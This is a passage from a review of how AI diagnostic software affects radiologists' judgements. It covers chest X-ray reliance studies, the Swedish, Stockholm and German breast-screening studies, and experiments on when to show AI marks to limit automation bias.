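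- **No learning.** The calculation uses radiologists who had only brief training with this program. They say that the conclusion holds unless someone can correct the mistakes.
- **No legal costs.** Regulators mostly approve such tools to support doctors and not to replace them.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the physician Eric Topol also argued in an editorial for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to RSNA (2025). *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) analysed the same chest X-ray data and also found that AI advice helped radiologists in some cases but not in all. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides for each case whether to consult a person and what to show them. The method can adjust without retraining when that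 person's time becomes more expensive. In tests that included real radiologists' readings, it did as well as or better than the alternatives tested.

### Which radiologists benefit

Agarwal and colleagues found that, with AI, 48% of the radiologists in groups B and C came closer to the panel's judgements. If a hospital could predict which radiologists would benefit, it could give AI only to them.

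Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such predictors in 140 radiologists from groups A and B, using 15 findings instead of two. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, which is sizeable given that radiologists' average errors without AI ran from 6.1 to 14.2.

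None of years of experience, specialising in chest imaging or previous use of AI predicted which radiologists benefited. When Yu and colleagues combined the three to predict each radiologist's gain, those with a high predicted gain improved by 0.07 points and those with a low predicted gain improved by 0.09.

Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. Measuring both from the same readings can create a false association, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge several X-rays without AI will look unskilled and will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI advice. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill and gain on different patients, and the strong association in the simpler analysis became too weak to distinguish from chance. The same problem may affect another result from Agarwal and colleagues, that AI helped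 radiologists who were unsure on their own, because the study grouped cases by the reading without AI. Grouping cases by the program's figure avoids the problem.

This does not contradict the Munich results, because the trainees whom false alarms misled most also gained most from correct marks.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and reached a partly different conclusion. He counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's average. He also measured how well radiologists judged their own accuracy, by comparing their average confidence with the share of answers they got right. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. Among those who judged it equally well, less accurate radiologists gained more. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, and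 a difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain.

These associations are weaker in some of Martin's checks, and neither was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists chosen to resemble Yu and colleagues' sample. His measure also favours readers who tend to call findings absent, because only about 6% of the findings were present, based on the frequencies that Agarwal and colleagues report. A reader who always answered "absent" would have scored about 94%, above the average radiologist. The less accurate radiologists in this analysis were therefore probably those who raised more false alarms, and AI may have helped them partly by making them stricter about calling a finding present.

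The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered more than which radiologist was reading the X-ray. When the estimate was within 20 points of the panel's average, AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points from that average, AI increased their error by 16.8 points, though this happened in only 371 readings.

AI probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but those that were 20 to 40 points too low reduced it by 2.7 points, possibly because the radiologists rated findings as more likely than the panel did. For the two main findings, they gave an average probability of 23%, while the panel judged about 15% to be present, so a figure that was too low moved them in the right direction. This result does not show that false reassurance is safe, especially when the program misses a clear abnormality. Yu and colleagues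 warn that the kind of patient may also explain part of the pattern, and suggest experiments that set the AI's output artificially.

### Why other studies found over-reliance

The Cologne radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions, while these radiologists gave AI too little weight. The same reader can do both. For example, a radiologist might put the probability of an opacity at 36% on her own and recommend follow-up. If the program wrongly gives 5%, the estimated weights predict that she will report 31%, which is below the one-in-three threshold for recommending follow-up. She has used only about a quarter of the program's evidence, yet an experimenter who had planted that error would count her as having followed wrong advice.

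The studies also differed in the form of the AI's advice and in how confident the readers were. In Cologne and Milan, the AI proposed a BI-RADS category, which a reader could simply copy. The chest X-ray program gave a percentage, which is harder to use because 30% can be worrying for one patient and reassuring for another. The Cologne beginners doubted their own skill, while the chest X-ray readers were working professionals with less reason to defer to the AI.

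Error rates differed even more. In Cologne, Milan and Munich, 30% to 50% of the test cases came with wrong advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an experiment with knee X-rays, explains why researchers choose such high rates. A nearly perfect AI would give readers little opportunity to rely on it too much, so the experiment deliberately used one that was wrong on 15 of 50 images. In the chest X-ray data, the program's figure was within 20 points of the panel's average in about 82% of readings. A reader who moves only a little towards the program will look too cautious when averaged over all of these readings, but too trusting when averaged over planted errors alone.

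Experiments with planted errors can show how much harm a wrong suggestion does, while Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight readers gave to the program's evidence compared with the weight it deserved. Neither measure can replace the other, because even a Bayesian reader, who gives the evidence the right weight, will sometimes follow a wrong suggestion.

Radiologists' responses to AI may also change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, they rejected 30% of the AI's alarms at first but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the alarms, while others rejected almost none.

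The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the program was, or that they checked its alarms less carefully. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the unchanged patient death rate is too coarse a measure to do so. Still, the change suggests that the low weight on AI advice that Agarwal and colleagues measured after a brief introduction may not last once radiologists use a program every day.

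## What happened when AI entered breast screening

Screening centres have introduced detection software twice, first in the United States from about 2000 and then in Europe from about 2020.

### Older detection programs in American mammography

The older computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked specks of calcium and possible masses for radiologists to check after first reading the mammogram unaided. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared American centres that began using CAD with centres that did not, before and after the change. At the centres that adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, while cancer detection rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that Fenton's team saw detection of in situ cancers, which are still confined to the milk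 ducts, rise by 34% with no matching rise in invasive cancers, though chance could explain the 34% rise (p = 0.09).

Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with or without computer-aided detection (CAD). The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Centres and radiologists had chosen whether to use CAD rather than being randomly assigned, so differences between patients or readers could have hidden a small gain from CAD.

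Cancer is rare among screened women, so nearly all of a program's marks are false, which helps to explain the disappointing results. A radiologist who takes the marks seriously will recall more healthy women, and one who learns to ignore them will gain little from the few correct ones.

### One reader or two in the Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was, as far as its researchers know, the first randomised trial of the newer AI software in mammography screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial, which randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women declined to take part.

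A computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her mammogram, so neither of them knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know. Before each reading session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden, and the second could see the first one's verdict. In the AI group, reading worked as follows:

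1. The program, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The developer had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% of them scored 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist saw the score in the list of cases and again beside the images.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious places. The radiologists had instructions to read the mammogram first and then turn on the marks.
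5. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

Lång and colleagues meant the scores to bias the readers. They expected radiologists who knew that cancer was rare among low scores to raise fewer false alarms there, and radiologists who knew that it was common among high scores to miss fewer cancers. This puts the prevalence effect to deliberate use. The cancers found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group show how sharply the scores separated them:

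| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |
| Extra high risk (part of score 10) | 490 | Two | 136 | 277.6 |

If a spot is ten times as common in women with cancer as in other women, then with these rates as priors, a woman with that spot has about a 0.2% chance of cancer at a score of 1–7 and about a 44% chance at a score of 10. The difference is smaller if the score already reflects the spot. The rates in the table also include only cancers that radiologists pursued when they knew the score.

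### Cancers, recalls and workload

The table gives the results for the whole trial, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
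| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0 to 2.2) | 1.9% (1.8 to 2.1) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% (1.4 to 1.6) | 1.4% (1.3 to 1.6) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | |

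Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support, compared with 262 without it, and recalled only seven more healthy women. Nearly all the reduction in work came from leaving out the second reader. Lång and colleagues counted readings and did not time them, but they estimate that the reduction among the first 80,000 women equals 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

The gain seems to have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. Subtracting those early counts from the final ones gives later rates of 7.2 per 1,000 with AI (94 cancers in about 13,000 women) and 4.6 without (59 in about 12,800). Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to read with the program, and perhaps trusting it more, as they saw the outcomes of the women they recalled. That is plausible, but chance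 could also produce a change of this size.

### The 12% fall in interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The 12% reduction corresponds to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the p-value is 0.41. Hall (2026) wrongly calls the decrease significant in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it nonsignificant.

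The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was acceptably close to standard reading, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that a programme can drop almost half of its readings without many more cancers appearing between rounds, but it is still unclear whether AI prevents interval cancers.

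The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in it overall. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers of cancers, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The next screening round would probably have found some of the 65. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused the woman any problems. These also count as hits in the sensitivity figure, and so may have inflated it.

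The types of extra cancer found with AI give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, but none of these was of the lowest grade. The other 53 were invasive, and 33 of those were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But triple-negative cancers tend to be aggressive, and radiologists found 16 of them with AI and six without it. The European panel takes the many small cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of benefit. The next screening round will be a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI brought diagnoses forward. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints in any of the trial's three reports.

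### Why the trial cannot count misled readers

MASAI compared two whole ways of running a screening programme. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the use of AI scores and marks, and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases, so the trial does not show how much each difference contributed to the results.

The trial also did not measure how often a radiologist changed a correct opinion because of the program. That would require the radiologist's opinion of the same mammogram without AI. The radiologists looked at the images before turning on the program's marks, but they had already seen its score, and the researchers do not report a separate first verdict. The researchers did not run the program on the control group's mammograms during the trial, so the radiologists' verdicts cannot be compared with those on similar mammograms read without AI.

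Lång and colleagues argue that the program did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. But the rate could also stay the same if false alarms rose among exams with high scores and fell among those with low scores, which is close to what the design was meant to encourage. The false-positive rate also does not measure how many cancers radiologists dismissed because the score was low.

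Radiologists often overruled the program. Across the whole trial, it flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 they recalled from this category had cancer (72%). This high rate suggests they may have set too strict a standard and cleared some women with cancer. To check, researchers would need to know how many of the cleared women were later diagnosed with cancer.

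A low score could also have misled readers, as the missing marks seem to have done in Nottingham, where readers found far fewer of the cancers that the program had missed. The trial's results put a limit on how many women this could have harmed. In earlier studies, the same version of the program gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group had a lower score. These women made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those with scores of 1–9, and some of their cancers would have been invisible on the mammogram. Readers could therefore have been quite poor at catching the cancers the program missed without much effect on the trial's totals. This limit excludes cancers that readers passed over and that will be found only at the next screening.

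Lång told AuntMinnie that her team is now running the program on the control group's mammograms, to see whether AI reduced false alarms among women with low scores and misses among women with high ones. This comparison would be informative because the score depends only on the images, so randomisation should make women with the same score similar in both groups. It would work best at a score of 10, where two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. At lower scores, the AI group had one reader instead of two, so any difference could come from the missing second reader rather than the program's influence.

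The results may also not apply to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save and AI would have to be compared with a single reader. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh and Amy Patel of the University of Kansas both raised this difference in interviews with Hall. Berg added that the trial covered one round of screening, so nobody knows whether the benefits will last.

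### Stockholm's third reader

ScreenTrustCAD was a non-randomised study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI program read every mammogram, and while reading, the radiologists did not know what the program had found. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the program's findings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a score threshold that sent examinations to the discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them.

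Because the three verdicts were separate, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist plus the program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and led to 4% fewer recalls (3 to 6% fewer). All three readers together found more cancers than two radiologists.

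When the radiologists discussed the flagged cases, they recalled women flagged only by the program less often than women flagged only by one radiologist. But among the women they recalled, cancer was more common in those flagged only by the program.

This suggests that in the discussion, radiologists gave less weight to the program's flags than to a colleague's. Suppose they recalled 100 women flagged by the program and 100 flagged by a colleague, and found cancer in 20 of the first group and five of the second. They would then seem to require stronger evidence before acting on the program's flags. If they recalled a few more women flagged by the program and a few fewer flagged by a colleague, they might find more cancers with the same number of recalls.

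The argument has the same weakness as the one from biopsy figures for BRCA carriers, because the average cancer rate among all recalled women does not give the chance of cancer in the borderline ones. The program's flags may include some cancers that are obvious once pointed out and many spots that are clearly harmless, with little in between. Radiologists could then recall few of these women and find cancer in many of them while judging every case by the same standard. A low recall rate alone would not show that they were discounting the program either, because two radiologists had already cleared every case that only the program flagged, which is a good reason for some doubt. Only follow-up of the women whom the discussion cleared could show how many cancers it missed.

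Some cancers that only a program catches are not subtle. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a program and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 11 cancers radiologists had missed had a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for the 15 the program had missed. Fourteen other radiologists then read all 26 and rated the first group "very likely" malignant in 32.5% of readings and the second in 19.5%. The difference in ratings could be due to chance, and there are too few cancers to say how common such cases are.

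Hernström and colleagues think the gain in MASAI may have been so much larger than the 4% in Stockholm partly because radiologists in MASAI could see the program's findings while reading. They also mention the different software. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, but the first fits the way radiologists in Stockholm discounted the program's findings. They saw those findings only after they had made up their minds, and the chest X-ray experiment showed that even readers who see AI figures from the start may give them too little weight.

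### "Normal" labels and warnings in Germany

The German study PRAIM is much larger than the Swedish ones but has a weaker design. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The program, Vara MG, ran on every mammogram, but radiologists saw its results only if they opened the case in Vara's own viewing software. It helped them in two ways:

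- **"Normal" label.** The program labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the list of cases. It did this for 56.7% of them.
- **Safety net.** For the most suspicious 1.5%, the program did nothing until the radiologist had read the mammogram. If she judged it unsuspicious, a warning appeared and showed her where to look again. She could accept or reject it.

Radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use Vara's viewer, so neither the women nor the mammograms were randomly assigned. The researchers put a case in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. During the study, they learned that some radiologists read the "normal" cases in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it made suspicious cases easier to examine and discuss with colleagues. Suspicious mammograms therefore tended to end up in the control group,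 which made it difficult to compare the two groups fairly.

To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to cases that could equally well have landed in either group, judging by who read them and whether the program had labelled them "normal". After this correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). Recalls fell by 2.5%, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, but the confidence interval runs from a 6.5% fall to a 1.7% rise.

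The main adjustment sorts the program's results into only two groups, "normal" and everything else. If radiologists also chose to read the most worrying of the unlabelled cases in their usual software, some bias would remain. Eisemann and colleagues added age, breast density and screening round to the calculation and got the same result, but these factors would not fully capture how suspicious a mammogram looked.

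In situ cancers accounted for more than half of the gain in detection, at rates of 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. In this respect, PRAIM's results look more like the old CAD results than MASAI's do, and overdiagnosis is a greater worry.

The clearest record of radiologists changing their minds in real screening comes from the safety net, which showed 2,233 warnings to radiologists who had just called the mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and the other might have flagged some of the same women.

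Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. As in Stockholm, this may mean that radiologists wanted stronger evidence to act on the program's warnings than on their own suspicions. They rejected 1,156 warnings, and the researchers plan to find out over two to three years how many of the women concerned had cancer.

The "normal" label could also lead radiologists to dismiss cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 labelled examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where neither reader submitted a report through Vara's viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. If the label caused the whole difference, it led radiologists in the AI group to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after warnings, although some of those 204 were not true gains.

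The difference of 16 is uncertain, partly because it is near the limit of what chance could produce. Also, a radiologist who spotted something odd on a mammogram labelled "normal" may have switched to her usual software to examine it, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. Radiologists recalled slightly more women with mammograms labelled "normal" in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8 per 1,000), which is hard to explain if the label simply made them less suspicious.

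Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on "normal" examinations and 67 seconds on the others. Part of that gap must be because the "normal" images were easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group. They also calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls, but the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label would have been missed in that round.

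## Changing when and how the AI's opinion is shown

In the Swedish trial, radiologists looked at each mammogram before turning on the program's marks, and the German warning appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. Neither study compared its arrangement with another, so neither shows whether the order protected radiologists from the program's mistakes. Smaller experiments have tested showing the output from the start, on request, after a recorded first opinion, and only in doubtful cases.

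### Marks on the screen from the start

Marks that are visible from the start draw the radiologist's eye to suspicious places and add no extra step, but she may stop looking for lesions the program has not marked. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) measured this effect with an artificial search task in *Worse in real life*. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. They were much less likely to find a T if the software had not marked it, and the difference was larger when one image in ten contained a T than when half did. The researchers suggest that people who expect marks on most targets demand more evidence before they report anything unmarked.

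Some of that caution is reasonable, as the design of another experiment shows. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancers on mammograms. In each condition, 100 of the 1,000 images contained a cancer copied from one of four real cases. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these images and healthy tissue in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Of the 900 healthy images, 225 had a false box. The chance of a cancer was therefore 26% in an image with a box and 2.9% in one without. A student who knew this would be right to want stronger evidence before reporting a cancer on an unmarked image. She would be relying too much on the boxes only if she raised her threshold further than those chances justify.

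### Marks on request

A program can instead give its opinion on a spot only when the reader points to it. She then has to search the image herself, and the absence of marks does not reassure her about areas she has not pointed to. But the program cannot alert her to a lesion she has not noticed. The Nijmegen radiologists had looked only briefly or not at all at 71 of the 165 cancers they missed without AI, and marks on request would probably have recovered few of those. Marks on request are better suited to lesions that the reader notices but misjudges.

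*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) described a workstation of this kind, on which readers could probe a spot to see the program's malignancy rating for it. Hupse and colleagues tested the idea again in 2013 with nine screening radiologists and three residents (radiologists in training), who read 200 examinations. They measured the area under part of the ROC curve, covering false-alarm rates up to 20% and counting only cancers that the reader had located correctly. The average was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with marks on request. Ordinary marks, which appeared after readers had recorded their findings, did not change the average.

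Those examinations included 17 cancers that screening had missed and 20 false alarms, but the reported gain is an average over the whole set, so it does not show how readers responded when the program was wrong. Kunar also objects that cancer was far more common in the set than in screening.

Drew and colleagues did test what happens when the software fails to mark a T. In a second experiment, 31 new students saw the software's opinion only after clicking on a place in the image. They did slightly better than without software when Ts were rare, and were no worse at finding the Ts that the software had missed. However, the researchers compared each way of showing marks only with showing no marks, not with the other way. They also rewarded good searching with points, which Kunar notes may have encouraged students to ask for the marks more often.

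In Kunar's version, students first said whether the image contained a cancer, then chose whether to see the boxes. They asked for them in only 34% of trials, and hardly more often when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers than students who saw the boxes from the start (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Radiologists might ask more often. Some of the students may have just wanted to finish, as Kunar discarded 14.3% of the data because answers were implausibly fast or too slow.

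### A recorded first opinion

If the reader commits to a judgement before she sees the AI's output, the output can't influence her first look. US regulators require this order for the older detection programs, according to Kunar. The extra step takes time, and the reader may keep her first opinion when the program correctly contradicts it. She may also search less carefully because she expects the program to catch what she misses. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew they would see the software's marks afterwards looked at less of the image than people who worked without software.

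Kunar's second experiment compared boxes that appeared from the start with boxes that always appeared after a first answer.

| | Boxes from the start | Boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the box was correct | 6% | 11% |

False alarms were about the same in both conditions. The improvement came mainly from images in which the box was in the wrong place. The difference could be due to chance for cancers with no box, which is the kind of error that caused the harm in Nottingham.

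Showing the boxes second may protect readers less than the improvement suggests. The students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so a student who believed a box around healthy tissue scored a hit if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. Kunar thinks the students trusted the box to have caught something they had missed. Their first look lasted 1.25 seconds and their second about half a second, and the second was too short for a fresh search. She also found no overall change in d′ but a looser threshold when the boxes came second. A looser threshold should have raised false alarms as well, and she calls the combination puzzling.

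Kunar recommends that all clinics have readers answer before seeing the program's marks by default, but whether this finds more cancers depends on how often the program fails. In her experiment, it failed on 40 of the 100 cancers. The published rates imply that students' miss rate for those 40 was between 14 and 28 percentage points lower when they answered first, depending on how she averaged the overall figures. For correctly marked cancers, it was 5 points higher. The two orders would find equally many cancers if the program failed on between 15% and 26% of them. If it failed less often than that, showing the marks from the start would find more.

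The evidence from radiologists is less encouraging, because deciding before they saw the AI's category did little to protect the Milan radiologists when that category was wrong. A box that contradicts a "no" may be easier to resist than a category one step from the radiologist's own, because a neighbouring category usually looks defensible.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, each rate 223 breasts on diagnostic mammograms. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with the AI program's output and their own first rating. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), upwards in 125 and downwards in 91.

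Residents mostly changed their ratings in the direction of the program's assessment. They lowered 67 ratings and raised 12 when it had found nothing, and raised 63 and lowered 3 when it indicated high suspicion.

Readings by the same resident, or of the same breast, tend to be similar, so they carry less information than 2,230 independent readings would. After the researchers corrected for this clustering, chance could explain why upward changes outnumbered downward ones and why the share of breasts rated 4 or 5 rose slightly. The rise in confidence remained statistically significant, with residents becoming more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. Their agreement with two experts about which breasts belonged in category 4 or 5 also rose, from 90.9% to 92.3%.

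That second result looks like a gain in skill. Among breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5, the residents' agreement with them rose from 72% to 82%, with no increase in false alarms. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 30 such breasts, and the experts' ratings are opinions, not biopsy results. Nobody re-read the images without AI, so a second look alone may have produced some of the gain.

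The changes in confidence are more worrying. In 325 readings, residents kept the category and changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their own judgement. When they changed the category, they gave that reason in 32% of readings, and in 37% they said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong AI advice. Of the 216 changed ratings, 80 moved further from the experts' category, but the study does not report how many of those followed an AI mistake.

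### AI only in doubtful cases

Residents later changed 27% of the first ratings they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those they were fully confident in. Readers therefore already rely on AI mostly when they are unsure. Some researchers have tried to base the rules for showing the AI's opinion on how confident the reader is.

Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested four radiologists with two to five years' experience of mammography. Each read 300 screening examinations, 60 of them with cancer. They recorded an assessment before seeing the AI program's marks and risk score, and could then revise it. An assessment of BI-RADS 0 or 3 counted as uncertain.

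The radiologists saw the AI's output on every case, not only the doubtful ones. The researchers used the recorded answers to calculate how several rules for the final decision would have performed. The table gives AUC on a 100-point scale, and d′ and c calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Who decides | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 83.04 | 67.3% | 87.3% | 1.59 | 0.35 |
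| Radiologist, after seeing the AI | 83.96 | 70.5% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| AI in uncertain cases, radiologist in the rest | 84.33 | 70.5% | 91.1% | 1.89 | 0.40 |
| Whichever of the two is more suspicious ("union") | 88.40 | 83.9% | 81.5% | 1.89 | −0.05 |

As the one exception to the union rule, the AI could not overrule a radiologist who had put the breast in category 1. The paper's abstract reports a specificity of 91.1% for this rule, but the detailed results report that figure for the rule in which AI decides uncertain cases. The paper also scores uncertain verdicts in two ways, and the table uses the one that matches the reported recall rates.

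Letting radiologists revise their verdicts barely improved d′, which fits the under-reliance that Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Most of the gain came from overruling the radiologist. The last two rules have the same d′ and differ only in threshold, so the union's much higher AUC overstates how well it performs at the threshold used for decisions. The union would recall 25.8% of cases, compared with 15.9% if AI decided the uncertain ones and 18.9% for radiologists alone. It may not improve much on the program alone, whose AUC the paper gives as 85.86 in one place and 88.14 in another.

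When AI decides the uncertain cases, its output cannot mislead radiologists, but no radiologist checks its decisions. The test also excluded examinations that experts had put in category 3, which are probably among the most doubtful a clinic sees. The researchers did not report separate results for cases the program got wrong.

Another approach uses the AI's uncertainty instead of the radiologist's. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. It sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, and advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment for the uncertain ones. The chest X-ray results suggest this could help, because the AI's middling probabilities were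 the ones that moved radiologists' judgements away from the expert panel's.

Sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. These figures do not show that readers were less biased. Bahl reported no significant differences in specificity, positive predictive value or AUC, so a looser threshold could explain much of the rise, although a small study could miss a real change in AUC.

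When readers used the new system, 94.6% of the women they called negative were healthy, compared with 66.4% when they read without AI. In ordinary screening that share is above 99% for any competent reader, so the test set must have contained many cancers.

Only cases in which the program was confidently wrong could show that bias had decreased. The most important of these are cancers in the "reliable negative" zone. Because that label marks the result as trustworthy, a radiologist might be more likely to miss the cancer than if she had seen an ordinary low score.

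### Which remedies have faced wrong advice

Researchers can also change what readers know about the display without changing the display itself. In the second experiment of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, an explicit warning about the harm wrong marks can do reduced participants' misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, and did not increase misses when the marks were right. The improvement was in d′, the ability to tell images with cancer from images without it, rather than in the threshold for reporting a cancer. Wrong marks still influenced participants, even though they had been told not to use the marks.

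Few of these remedies have faced wrong advice in the hands of radiologists:

| Remedy | Tests that measured the effect of wrong advice | Tests of average performance only |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on request | Students (Drew and colleagues, Kunar) | Radiologists and residents (Hupse and colleagues) |
| Recorded first opinion | Students (Kunar), breast radiologists (Pesapane and colleagues) | Residents (Cîrlig and colleagues), radiologists (Ahmadinejad and colleagues) |
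| AI decides when the reader is unsure | None | Radiologists (Ahmadinejad and colleagues) |
| Program reports its own uncertainty | None | Readers in Bahl's study |
| Warning about wrong marks | Laboratory participants | None |

In Milan, heatmaps were associated with half as many biased readings. Radiologists have also seen heatmaps alongside wrong advice on their screens, but always in the last session. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) recommend training, standard reading workflows and AI that explains its output, but they did not test any of these.

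### What a jury might think

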